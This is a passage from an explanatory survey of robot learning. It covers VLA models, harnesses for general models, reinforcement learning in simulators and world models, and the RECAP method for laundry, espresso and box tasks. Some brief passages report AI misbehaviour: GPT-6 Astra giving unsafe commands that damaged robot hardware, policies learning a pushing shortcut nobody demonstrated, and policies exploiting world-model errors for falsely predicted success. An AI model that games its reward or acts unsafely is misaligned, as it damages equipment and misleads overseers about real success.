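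Results on real robots are harder to compare. The Qwen Team reports that Qwen-VLA averaged 76.9% success on a physical two-armed robot with unfamiliar objects, lighting and layouts. The model succeeded in 26.6% of trials on simulated tasks with moving objects, without having trained on those tasks.

### Leaving actions as words, points or code

Another option is to let the general model do what it already does well and leave the exact movements to other software. The model can give a VLA short instructions, mark points in an image or write a program.

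Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-R1.5*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give positions in an image as points, written as ordinary numbers from 0 to 1,000, so the centre is (500, 500). It can mark a kettle's handle or list several points along a path. In long tasks, the same model plans the next step, marks where to act, checks the result and suggests a correction. To teach it to notice mistakes, the researchers made about 800,000 training examples, for instance by removing or swapping steps in correct plans and by cutting off videos before the task was complete.

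Training on points can also prepare a model to become a VLA. When Yuan and colleagues added a flow-matching head and a small amount of robot data, their model reached 92.4% on one simulated benchmark and beat π0.5 by over 20%. They argue that a backbone that can already identify where and how to act needs fewer demonstrations. If this holds for other robots, developers could collect fewer demonstrations, which are the most expensive kind of data.

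*EmbodyAgent* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to control a simulated arm by writing Python. Its programs can call only two robot functions. One returns camera images and the arm's state, and the other moves the arm one small step. The model explains its plan, then writes the code, which may contain loops and conditions.

The researchers trained the student model in two steps. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 100 successful runs from a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The student then made attempts in groups of eight, with every attempt in a group beginning from the same starting state. A success earned 1 point, minus 0.05 for each program that crashed, and training made the student more likely to repeat attempts that scored above their group's average.

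| Stage | Successes in 100 test runs |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14 |
| After reinforcement learning | 84 |

The original model failed every time because it did not follow the required output format. Fine-tuning largely fixed the formatting, but most runs still failed. The improvement from reinforcement learning is too large to be chance, but the exact figure is somewhat optimistic because Dai and colleagues reported the version with the best test score instead of choosing it on separate data. They also trained the model only once.

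Their reward also unexpectedly reinforced habits that made programs crash, because a success with errors still scored far above a failure. Error messages from crashed programs stayed in the model's input, and some attempts succeeded after several crashes. For a time, crashing programs affected over 60 of the 100 test runs. The success rate kept rising for several rounds after the errors began to spread, so the researchers could only see the problem by counting each type of failure separately.

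### Can a simple harness beat a VLA?

A harness is the software that gives a model its observations, offers it tools and carries out its decisions. Qu and colleagues claim that a general model with no training on robot data can outperform VLAs when it is given a simple harness. They tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ten simulated household tasks, such as collecting rubbish and setting mousetraps.

In RoboHarness, a harness built by Qu and colleagues, the model clicks on points in a camera image. The software tracks the points and uses a depth camera to find their positions in the room. The model then specifies a relation between points, such as the gripper touching a handle or a key lining up with a lock. The software searches for a reachable arm position that satisfies the relation and plans a path to it. Qu and colleagues prove that such relations can describe any grasp and any placement of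 one rigid object relative to another. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the right points, and it doesn't cover cloth or an object that slips in the gripper.

RoboHarness averaged 44.5% on a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, compared with 34.8% for G0.5, the best VLA, and 28.1% for π0.5. It had the highest score on six of the ten tasks, but it earned full marks in only 11 of 50 runs and made no progress at canning meat. With five runs per task, its average is uncertain by about eight points in either direction, and G0.5's score is uncertain too, so the 9.7-point lead over G0.5 is encouraging but not conclusive.

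For each task, a person also gave the model a written prompt with the steps to follow and the mistakes to avoid. Qu and colleagues explain that models often come up with good plans but then knock things over or get stuck. The result is still useful, because writing a procedure by hand takes much less work than collecting thousands of demonstrations. But it doesn't show that a general model could have done the tasks without a person's plan.

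In the test with 100 objects, three general models with RoboHarness each picked up between 68 and 86, more than any of the robot policies. This comparison is less fair because the robot policies were fine-tuned for LIBERO and worked at a LIBERO table, while RoboHarness controlled a different robot that picked objects up from the floor.

Other experiments partly support the claim. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra choose the positions of both grippers on RoboDojo, without a learned robot policy. It succeeded in 22.5% of trials and ranked above all 40 robot policies. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% with the same harness, so the result depends heavily on the model. Astra and the other general models were given a written description of each task and its scoring, but the robot policies were not.

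Astra's lead came from tasks that depend on understanding. It stacked blocks according to an instruction in 40% of trials, compared with 2.7% for the best robot policy. It did worse on tasks that require precision. It built a tower in 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best robot policy, and averaged 4% across all precision tasks, while G0.5 averaged 20.4%. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on physical robots because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment.

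Combining the two approaches often works better than using either alone. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) compared Astra alone with Astra correcting the movements that the VLA π0.5 proposed. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 26% of trials and the combination in 48%. π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements in the combined runs. On ten simpler tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm, Astra alone succeeded in 98% of trials, the combination in 92% and π0.5 alone in 36%. A VLA is therefore most useful on tasks that need practised movements it has learned well.

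Lai and colleagues provide the broadest test, with over 470,000 simulated runs. They had general models write control programs that could call π0.5 or move the gripper directly. The table gives success rates for programs written by Claude Opus 5.5.

| Benchmark | π0.5 alone | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, standard | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| LIBERO-PRO, altered tasks | 58.6% | 95.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, two arms | 76.6% | 88.6% |
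| RoboCasa365, kitchen tasks without driving | 29.1% | 37.6% |
| RoboDojo | 9.6% | 28.1% |
| VLABench, language and common sense | 25.5% | 68.3% |

The programs helped most where π0.5 could not adapt to a change or reason about the task, and did not help where π0.5 already did well. Opus had revised each program over eight rounds of practice runs, and π0.5 had no comparable practice. When Lai and colleagues instead asked general models to give gripper positions directly, most runs failed, even with Opus and extended reasoning. Astra ranked first on RoboDojo but also failed in more than three-quarters of its trials, which is consistent with this result.

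The case against VLAs is weakest on speed. Qu and colleagues report no running times and limit their runs by simulator steps, so the model's inference time doesn't count toward the limit. The Galbot Team found that a 30-second walking run needed 250 calls to Astra averaging 40 seconds each, or about two hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulator paused during each call. EmbodyAgent is much faster, but a successful run still took a median of 136 seconds, including simulation, while human demonstrations of LIBERO tasks last about eight seconds.

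Writing the program in advance removes most of the delay. Lai and colleagues measured 0.5 to 10 control steps a second when a general model was used during the run, and 16.7 to 25 when a finished program ran alone. They then let the program call the model only after a failure. With a stronger robot policy than π0.5, this raised success on RoboCasa365 from 65.6% to 77.3%, and more than half of the runs finished without a call. The robot still has to wait for the model's answer after a failure, which may be acceptable if a cup is lying on its side but not if it is rolling towards the edge of the table.

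## Reinforcement learning of robot policies in simulators with success as the reward

EmbodyAgent made most of its progress by training in a simulator, where a program can check each attempt and reset the scene. VLAs can train the same way. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations and then had it attempt simulated tasks repeatedly. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the simulator registered the task as complete and 0 otherwise.

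The official OpenVLA-OFT always outputs the same movement for the same observation, so reinforcement learning has no alternative movements to compare. Li and colleagues therefore rebuilt it to sample action tokens according to their probabilities.

### Scoring attempts against each other

The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from work on language models. PPO normally needs a value function to estimate advantages, but GRPO does without one. As in EmbodyAgent's training, the robot attempts each task several times from the same starting state (eight in this case), and the group's own results provide the comparison:

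advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer.

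If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the group provides no signal. Li and colleagues discard these groups and keep sampling until they have a full batch of groups with mixed results.

Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a robot bumps a cup, straightens it and finishes the task, training makes the bump more likely along with the useful actions. This effect should average out over many attempts, because bumps are more common in failures, but it makes learning less efficient.

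Li and colleagues also made the robot try more varied movements. They raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which flattens the probabilities. With two possible tokens, for example, a split of 90% to 10% becomes roughly 80% to 20%. PPO and GRPO usually stop rewarding an update once it has raised an action's probability by 20%, which takes an action that starts at 1% to only 1.2%. Li and colleagues increased this limit to 28%. These two changes and the discarding of uniform groups each added 10 to 15 percentage points on LIBERO's long tasks. They also dropped the KL penalty to save memory and let the policy move further from the demonstrations.

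### Why demonstrations come first

Li and colleagues tested how much the starting policy matters on five tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots.

| Demonstrations per task | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Without demonstrations, the robot never succeeded, so all attempts in a group got the same reward and provided no training signal. A very low success rate is almost as bad. On a task of picking up two bottles, the policy trained on 100 demonstrations started at 1.2% success and reached only 4.3%. If every attempt has a 1.2% chance of success, only about 9% of groups contain a success. With 1,000 demonstrations, the policy started at 29.7%, which gives mixed results in about 94% of groups, and reached 68.3%.

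Partial rewards can make demonstrations less important. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated arm a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for putting it in the right place. They used PPO to train both the released OpenVLA model, which initially did poorly on the task, and a copy that had first been fine-tuned on 140 demonstrations. Both ended up with similar rewards, but the fine-tuned copy needed roughly half as much PPO training.

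The demonstrations also have to suit the simulator. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on real demonstrations alone, then trained it with reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy had barely improved after more than three million steps. Adding simulated demonstrations before the reinforcement learning solved the problem.

### Practice in place of demonstrations

Once a policy succeeds occasionally, practice can replace many demonstrations. The table gives Li and colleagues' success rates on LIBERO.

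| Demonstrations per task | All tasks, before | All tasks, after | Long tasks, before | Long tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% | 86.5% | 98.5% |

The policy did better with one demonstration per task followed by practice than with 50 demonstrations per task and no practice. On 12 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, where each policy had 1,000 demonstrations per task, practice raised the average success rate from 38.3% to 68.8%.

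These results relied on more than the single demonstration of each task. OpenVLA had already trained on a very large set of robot recordings, and the practice required a simulator, hundreds of starting scenes and a program to detect success in each task. LIBERO and RoboTwin come with all three, but someone would have to build them for a new kitchen or factory, which could take longer than recording another 49 demonstrations.

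### Pushes that nobody demonstrated

In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasps the can, carries it over and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in other tasks that involve placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut" and present it as a more efficient solution that the policy discovered.

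Whether people would want the robot to push an object depends on factors the reward doesn't measure. Pushing a sealed can is probably fine, but an open can might spill and a rough one might scratch the table. Someone who asks a robot to place a vase to the right of a lamp may well expect it to lift the vase. The success check gives pushing and lifting the same reward of 1, so training favours whichever works more often. Li and colleagues don't report asking anyone which method they preferred.

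The can does end up in the right place, so this isn't a clear case of reward hacking. But the policy would learn a harmful shortcut in the same way. The demonstrations showed how people do the task, and a KL penalty would have kept the policy closer to them, but it would also have made useful discoveries less likely. A developer who wants the robot to find new methods, but only acceptable ones, has to reward more than success.

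### Probabilities for continuous movements

PPO and GRPO both need to know how an update has changed the probability of an action that the robot took:

ratio = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

For a policy that writes tokens, the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A flow-matching policy, such as π0.5, turns noise into a movement over a series of steps and doesn't directly provide the movement's probability. Finding it requires calculating how much the steps stretch or compress the space around the movement. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *π_RL* that this calculation is inaccurate with the small number of steps that robot policies use. The steps are also deterministic, which limits exploration.

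Chen and colleagues solve both problems by adding a little random noise to the steps. Each noisy step is then a draw from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate. Suppose the network proposes moving a value from 3.0 to 3.4 cm, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm takes it to 3.9 cm. If the attempt succeeds, training shifts the proposal towards 3.9 cm. Shifting it to 3.6 cm makes the step to 3.9 cm about 38% more likely.

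*π_RL* has two versions of this idea. In Flow-Noise, a small extra network learns how much noise to add, and training uses the probability of the whole sequence of steps instead of the probability of the final movement. After training, the developers discard the extra network and run the policy without noise. Flow-SDE uses a fixed noise schedule and adds a correction to each step so the noise doesn't change the overall distribution of movements.

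Flow-SDE treats each denoising step as a separate decision, so a task of 50 action chunks with four steps each has 200 decisions instead of 50. To bring the number back to 50, Flow-SDE adds noise at only one randomly chosen step in each chunk.

Chen and colleagues then apply PPO to whole action chunks, a method called action-chunked PPO. The policy makes one decision per chunk, and the reward for that decision is the sum of the rewards for the chunk's actions. This leaves fewer decisions between a choice and its result. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 single actions away keeps less than 1% of its value, while the same reward 50 ten-action chunks away keeps about 61%.

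The drawback of treating a chunk of actions as one unit is that training can't separate a good start from a bad end. Probabilities also change faster for chunks than for single tokens. A chunk of eight actions, with seven tokens each, has 56 tokens. If an update makes each token 1% more likely, the whole chunk becomes about 75% more likely, far beyond the usual 20% limit. Developers who calculate one probability ratio per chunk may therefore need smaller updates than those who calculate one per token.

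### Conditions outside the training range

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on one type of task, in which a simulated arm puts an object on a plate. During training, they varied the positions and used 16 objects and 16 table surfaces. The supervised policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by planning software. More demonstrations, up to 64,000, did not improve it. The reinforcement learning policy trained with PPO for about 42 hours on one graphics processor. The table gives average success rates over three random seeds.

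| Condition | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Same range as in training | 78% | 94% |
| New table surface | 72% | 84% |
| Strong moving texture over the objects and arm | 56% | 63% |
| Strong visual noise over the whole image | 51% | 67% |
| New object | 45% | 71% |
| New receptacle instead of the plate | 62% | 75% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67% | 89% |
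| New positions of the object and plate | 57% | 81% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 34% | 80% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 29% | 75% |

The reinforcement learning policy did better in every row, but it also started from a higher success rate, so a more useful comparison of how they cope with change is the share of its original success each policy lost. When the arm started in a new pose, the supervised policy lost 57% and the reinforcement learning policy lost 15%. The losses were 63% and 21% when the object moved during the attempt, and 42% and 24% with new objects.

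The policy trained by reinforcement learning had no consistent advantage over the supervised policy when only the appearance of the scene changed. With a new table surface, the supervised policy lost 8% of its success and the reinforcement learning policy lost 10%. With the strong texture, they lost 29% and 33% respectively, and the reinforcement learning policy grasped the right object slightly less often. With a new receptacle, both lost about a fifth of their success.

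This pattern makes sense because during practice the arm reaches many positions that no demonstration showed and sometimes recovers from a failed grasp, so it learns what to do in those situations. Practice doesn't show it any new textures. But the comparison probably overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning, because the planning software's demonstrations were efficient, direct movements. Human demonstrations that included recoveries might have closed part of the gap.

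Li and colleagues ran a similar test on LIBERO, training on nine tasks and testing on a tenth. Supervised fine-tuning often reduced success on the tenth task to zero, while reinforcement learning improved it, in one case from 43% to 72%. However, the starting model had apparently trained on one demonstration of each of the ten tasks, so the tenth was not entirely new, and the experiment shows at least partly that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

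*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) trained π0.5 with *π_RL*'s method on the standard LIBERO tasks, whose scenes vary little, and then tested it with swapped scenes and changed tasks. Training changed the success rate on these tests by no more than four percentage points. Practice seems to help a policy generalise only if it is varied enough to stop the policy from relying on memorised movements.

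Researchers also disagree about which algorithm to use. Liu and colleagues found that PPO consistently beat GRPO, even when all attempts in a group began from the same state. They suggest that GRPO's advantages become unstable because each action changes the situation the robot faces next. The question is still open, because they used one task and two training runs per algorithm, and Li and colleagues got excellent results with GRPO on other tasks.

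### From the simulator to a real robot

Three studies tested whether the gains from reinforcement learning in a simulator carry over to real robots. The figures from before reinforcement learning are for policies that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

| Policy and tasks | Real demonstrations | Before | After | Real trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVLA-RL, four tasks with two arms | None | 17.5% | 38.5% | 200 |
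| Shi and colleagues, OpenVLA, four tasks with one arm | 20–50 per task | 40.0% | 64.0% | 164 |
| Shi and colleagues, π0.5, the same four tasks | 20–50 per task | 45.9% | 66.1% | 164 |
| FetchMan, a humanoid that fetches a bowl | None | 56.7% | 73.3% | 30 |

The average for SimpleVLA-RL hides large differences. Success at stacking bowls rose from 38% to 70%, close to the 76% that the policy achieved in simulation. Success at placing an empty cup rose only from 2% to 10%, although the simulated figure was 94%. (The paper's text names a different task in place of the cup task, so this second comparison is less certain.)

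Shi and colleagues trained on both simulated practice and real demonstrations, an approach called sim-real co-training. When they trained π0.5 to pick up and place objects without the real demonstrations, it succeeded in 6.3% of real trials, compared with 81.3% for the full method. Varying the simulator's textures more heavily raised the 6.3% rate only to 10.9%. When they instead replaced the simulated practice with 1,000 altered copies of the real videos, π0.5 succeeded in 67.2% of trials. Real demonstrations therefore accounted for most of the success on this task, and practice added to it. Practice helped π0.5 much more on drawer opening, raising its success rate from 10% to 65%.

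*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy without real data for a robot that is harder to control, the Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot had to walk to a bowl and pick it up. A separate controller, trained beforehand, handled walking and balance. The policy sent this controller a walking speed and a body height, and set targets for the waist, right arm and gripper, for a total of 15 numbers ten times a second.

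A script generated 150,000 demonstrations in about as many simulated homes, with random lighting, textures and camera positions. Success in simulation rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, and then stopped improving. Rayyan and colleagues attribute the plateau to information that the policy lacks. The script has access to the bowl's location and keeps track of whether the robot is walking, reaching or grasping. The policy has to infer the current stage from one set of camera images and joint readings, and it often starts to grasp while the bowl is still too far away. Training on corrections from the script, as in DAgger, wouldn't help much because the corrections would depend on the same hidden information.

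Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO that adds noise to flow matching much as Flow-SDE does, raised success in simulation to 83%. The robot learned to keep walking until it could reach the bowl. On the real robot, successes rose from 17 to 22 in 30 trials. Five extra successes could be due to chance, but the gain is about the same size as in simulation. When the robot started next to the bowl, reinforcement learning added only one success in 22 trials, which fits the explanation that the main problem was deciding when to stop walking.

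The same training barely improved the policy with 5,000 demonstrations, which started at 40% success and peaked at 42%. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this to a weak policy producing too many groups in which every attempt fails. But if every attempt had a 40% chance of success, 98% of groups would have mixed results, so this explanation works only if the successes were concentrated in a few easy scenes. A policy for many kinds of object also started at 40% but reached 62%. It had learned from 350,000 demonstrations and practised with twice as many groups per update. The variety of the demonstrations may therefore matter as much as the initial success rate.

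*FetchMan* also shows how poorly simulated scores can predict real ones. Rayyan and colleagues changed the image encoder in one cloned policy and the way joint targets were expressed in another. The two policies succeeded in 42% and 45% of simulated trials but failed every real walking-and-grasping trial. Developers who work in simulation therefore need to test on hardware early, and some prefer to train on the real robot from the start.

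### Learned world models as simulators

Someone has to model every object and surface in a conventional simulator. A world model avoids this work by learning from recordings to predict what the robot will observe after a given action. The policy can then be trained on these predictions.

In *VLA-RFT*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a world model to predict the results of several action sequences and trained the policy with GRPO on the scored predictions. They report better performance after 400 training iterations than a supervised baseline achieved after 150,000. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in iterations, because each of the 400 iterations includes predicting several possible futures, and the world model has to be trained first.

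Han and Yilmaz (*Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model*, 2026) also trained their world model to infer which action led from one state to the next, much as OpenAI's labelling model did for Minecraft videos. This encourages the model to represent details that matter for control. After practising inside the frozen world model, their policy succeeded in 92.8% of trials on eight simulated tasks, compared with 79.8% for a policy that used an ordinary world model.

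Training on predicted attempts can also teach a policy to recover from mistakes. In *WMPO* (2025), a robot had to fit a square piece over a stick. After a collision, the cloned policy kept pushing the piece against the stick until time ran out. The policy trained on predicted attempts learned to lift the piece, realign it and try again.

The policy can learn to exploit errors in the world model's predictions. Suppose the model was trained on thousands of successful grasps and few failures. When the gripper closes just beside a mug, the model may still predict that the mug rises. The policy is then rewarded for this falsely predicted success, and training makes the near miss more common. *WorldGuide* (2026) calls the underlying problem success bias, in which the model represents failures as very similar to successes, so the policy receives too small a penalty for them. Its remedy is to train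 the world model on many failures, including pairs of similar attempts in which one succeeded and the other failed.

Errors also build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. If every predicted chunk has a 5% chance of going seriously wrong, a three-chunk prediction stays accurate 86% of the time, but a 20-chunk prediction stays accurate only 36% of the time. *WISE* (2026) therefore starts from real situations in which the robot is interacting with something, predicts the results of several possible actions, and limits how far ahead each prediction goes.

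Short predictions reduce the errors but can miss later consequences, such as a grasp that holds at first but slips on the way to the shelf. As with the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments, the success predicted by a frozen world model may keep rising while real success falls. Developers will notice this only if they regularly test the policy outside the world model.

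## Improving a robot on real tasks with outcome labels and human corrections

Practice on a physical robot needs no simulator or world model, but every attempt takes real time, and a person has to judge it and put the objects back. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence showed in *π\*0.6* (2025) that a large VLA can still learn a good deal this way. Their robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. Their method, RECAP, is short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies".

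In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says that performance on these tasks had levelled off as the team kept adding the same kind of demonstration data. In its announcement of the model, also titled *π\*0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) explains that demonstrations easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

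π\*0.6 builds on π0.6, a successor to π0.5 with a backbone of 4 billion parameters and a flow-matching action head of 860 million. It controls two arms through joint angles and gripper commands, 50 times a second. Each round of RECAP has five steps:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy. A person labels each run a success or a failure, and in some runs takes over to correct a mistake.
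2. A value function trains on all the runs of that task so far.
3. The value function gives each action an advantage, and a program marks the action as positive or negative.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, together with their marks.
5. From then on, the robot's input always includes the words "Advantage: positive".

Before the first round, the model is pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, marked in the same way. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of the target task, with every action marked positive. Each later round starts again from the pretrained model, because Amin and colleagues found that this kept the policy from drifting over several rounds.

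### A value function that predicts the time left

The reward is the same for every task:

- −1 for each step before the end
- 0 at the end of a successful run
- a large penalty at the end of a failed run

If a robot is 300 steps away from finishing a successful run, its return is −300. Amin and colleagues divide returns by the maximum length of the task so that all values lie between −1 and 0. With a maximum of 1,000 steps, −300 becomes −0.30. A failed run gets a value near the bottom of the scale.

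The value function is a smaller vision-language model that reads the camera images and the instruction. It assigns a probability to each of 201 bins that cover the range of possible returns. If the bins are evenly spaced, each is about 0.005 wide, which corresponds to about five steps in a 1,000-step task. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains the return the robot got. The value is the average over all the bins, weighted by their probabilities.

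The bins let the model represent a situation that could end in very different ways. Suppose a robot has an 80% chance of finishing in 200 steps, which counts as −0.20, and a 20% chance of failing, which counts as −1. The value is 0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.36. If a better grip cuts the chance of failure to 5%, the value rises to −0.24, even though finishing would still take 200 steps.

In the Playhouse, raters placed an average of 14 marks on each episode to show where the agent made progress. RECAP needs only one label per run, and its value function learns to estimate progress within a run by comparing many runs. These estimates reflect average results across all the sources of the data, including human operators and earlier versions of the policy, so they may not match what the newest policy would achieve. Amin and colleagues note that more advanced estimators exist, but they found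 this one simple and very reliable.

### How much an action helped

To judge an action, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second of movement:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value afterwards − value before

In a task with a maximum of 1,000 steps, the 50 steps cost 50/1,000 = 0.05. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value is −0.40 at the start:

- If the value rises to −0.30, the advantage is −0.05 + 0.10 = +0.05.
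- If it rises to −0.35, the advantage is −0.05 + 0.05 = 0.
- If it falls to −0.45, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.10.

In the first case, the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. In the second, it worked at the expected speed. In the third, it may have crumpled a sleeve that was already folded.

This helps to find the action that caused a failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot picks it up at the wrong angle, it may struggle much later to insert it. A value function trained on enough crooked grasps will output a lower value as soon as the robot makes one, so the grasp gets a negative advantage. GRPO, as used in SimpleVLA-RL, would give every action in the failed run the same negative advantage. The value function can't detect the mistake, though, if no camera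 shows the angle of the grip.

A program then marks the actions with the highest advantages as positive and the rest as negative. During practice on a task, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own runs were positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10%, because the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy and they wanted it to learn from its fastest work. Because the marks are relative, an action with an advantage of +0.05 is still marked negative if too many others have higher advantages.

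### Training on good and bad actions together

The researchers insert the mark as text just before the actions, and the rest of the training is supervised. The model learns which movements tend to follow "Advantage: positive" and which tend to follow "Advantage: negative". The researchers leave the mark out of 30% of the examples, so the model also learns which movements are common overall.

Bayes' rule shows why asking for a positive advantage improves the policy:

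π(a | positive, o) = π(a | o) × P(positive | a, o) / P(positive | o)

The robot in the earlier example grasps a mug from above 60% of the time and from the side 40% of the time. If 30% of its grasps from above and 80% of those from the side are marked positive, then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 50% of all its grasps are positive. Grasps from the side make up 0.32 / 0.50 = 64% of the positive ones. When the robot's input includes "Advantage: positive", it therefore grasps from the side 64% of the time instead of 40%.

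RECAP never calculates the probability of an action, which policy gradients need and flow matching makes hard to compute. It can also use old data from people and earlier policies.

Developers can strengthen the effect when the robot runs by raising the ratio P(positive | a, o) / P(positive | o) to a power β. With β = 2, the share of side grasps in the example rises to about 83%. Amin and colleagues relied mainly on the threshold for positive marks, though they sometimes used β values between 1.5 and 2.5. They warn that high values can make the robot's motions too aggressive.

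The formula only changes how often the robot does things that already appear in the data, because multiplying a probability of zero by any ratio still gives zero. This keeps the policy near familiar behaviour, much as a KL penalty does. It also means new solutions have to come from the policy's own randomness or from a person. Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration naive for this reason.

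*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, reports that each round uses about 200 hours of processing on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, with a range of 20 to 520 hours. The finished policy runs no slower than the original, because the robot does not need the value function while it works.

### Taking over from the robot

DAgger needs an expert to supply the right action for every situation the robot reaches, but a person watching a two-armed robot can't give the right angle for each of a dozen joints 50 times a second.

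Human-gated DAgger is more practical. A person watches the robot, decides when to take over, steers it out of trouble by teleoperation and then hands back control. The recording shows how to recover from situations the policy actually gets into. RECAP collects corrections the same way, but it also learns from the robot's unaided runs, which human-gated DAgger does not.

Amin and colleagues always mark corrections as positive, regardless of the value function's estimate. They assume, as in DAgger, that the expert's action is the right one. Overriding the value function also guards against scoring errors. To rescue a badly folded shirt, a person may have to unfold it first, which makes the task look further from completion for a few seconds. A value function trained on few rescues could score these movements as a setback, and the policy would learn to avoid the actions most needed to recover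 from mistakes.

The assumption fails when the person is slow, clumsy or late. A hesitant correction is still marked positive, so the policy may learn the hesitation. Taking over also interrupts the robot's movement, and even an expert may be awkward at first. As the policy for T-shirts and shorts approached the expert operator's speed, it became hard to give useful corrections, so the team used only the robot's own runs. Amin and colleagues conclude that corrections are good for fixing large mistakes, but speed and fine details have to come from practice.

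Rescues can also bias the value function. Suppose a robot often drops a box and a person always steps in to save the run. The recorded runs end in success, so the value function may learn that a dropped box is a minor problem. Runs without intervention guard against this because they show what happens when the robot is left alone.

HIL-SERL, a system that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented in 2024, evaluates human corrections instead of assuming that they are right. It trains a small policy continuously while the robot practises, and a person intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. HIL-SERL stores the corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of the data for each update from this store. It learns how good each action is from the same success signal that it uses for the robot's own attempts, so it can rate a correction as poor. Its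 developers reported near-perfect success on precise assembly tasks after one to two and a half hours of training on each. Training is much faster than with RECAP, but it produces a small policy for a single task.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

The table shows the main tasks and the runs that the team collected for them in 2025.

| Task | Time limit | Runs without help | Runs with corrections |
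|---|---|---|---|
| Take a T-shirt or shorts from a basket, fold and stack | 200 seconds | 300 per round | None |
| Fold varied laundry | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 |
| Build, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 per round | 360 per round |

The varied laundry included 11 item types, but the team measured performance on button-up shirts, which are among the hardest. An espresso attempt counted as a failure if the robot dropped the portafilter or spilled the coffee. The boxes were for a real factory that packs chocolates in them.

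The final policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs on every task except the varied laundry. Compared with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, practice more than doubled successes per hour for varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, the success rate started close to the maximum, so most of the gain was in speed, with 50% more successes per hour after two rounds. For boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second.

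Physical Intelligence makes the stronger claim in its announcement that practice more than doubled the success rate for espresso. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that failures halved. If the success rate more than doubled, it started below 50%, and a final rate above 90% would then mean that failures fell at least fivefold. The team published most of its results only as bar charts, so the claim of halved failures is safer to rely on.

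The company also filmed long sessions. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, another folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and a third assembled 59 boxes in the factory. Hausman points out that almost any robot skill already has an impressive video, because developers can keep recording until they get a perfect take. Picking out a perfect take is much harder when each one runs for several hours without interruption, though a long video still doesn't give a failure rate.

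The team trained a separate policy for each task and tested it in the setting where it had practised, so the results are little evidence of how well the policies would do elsewhere. Tobias Springenberg, also of Physical Intelligence, says in the same interview that learning to press coffee grounds better does not improve box folding. He expects the experience of many specialist policies to eventually improve the general model, and the company's later model π0.7 did learn from such experience.

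### Comparisons with other training methods

On the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues trained policies with two other methods on the same data as the final RECAP policy. Advantage-weighted regression imitates every action but gives it a weight that depends on its advantage:

weight = e^(advantage / β)

With β = 0.05, advantage-weighted regression gives an action with an advantage of +0.05 a weight of 2.7 and an action with an advantage of −0.10 a weight of 0.14. The better action counts about 20 times as much, so the method nearly discards the worse one. RECAP keeps both and labels them as better or worse for the model. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower.

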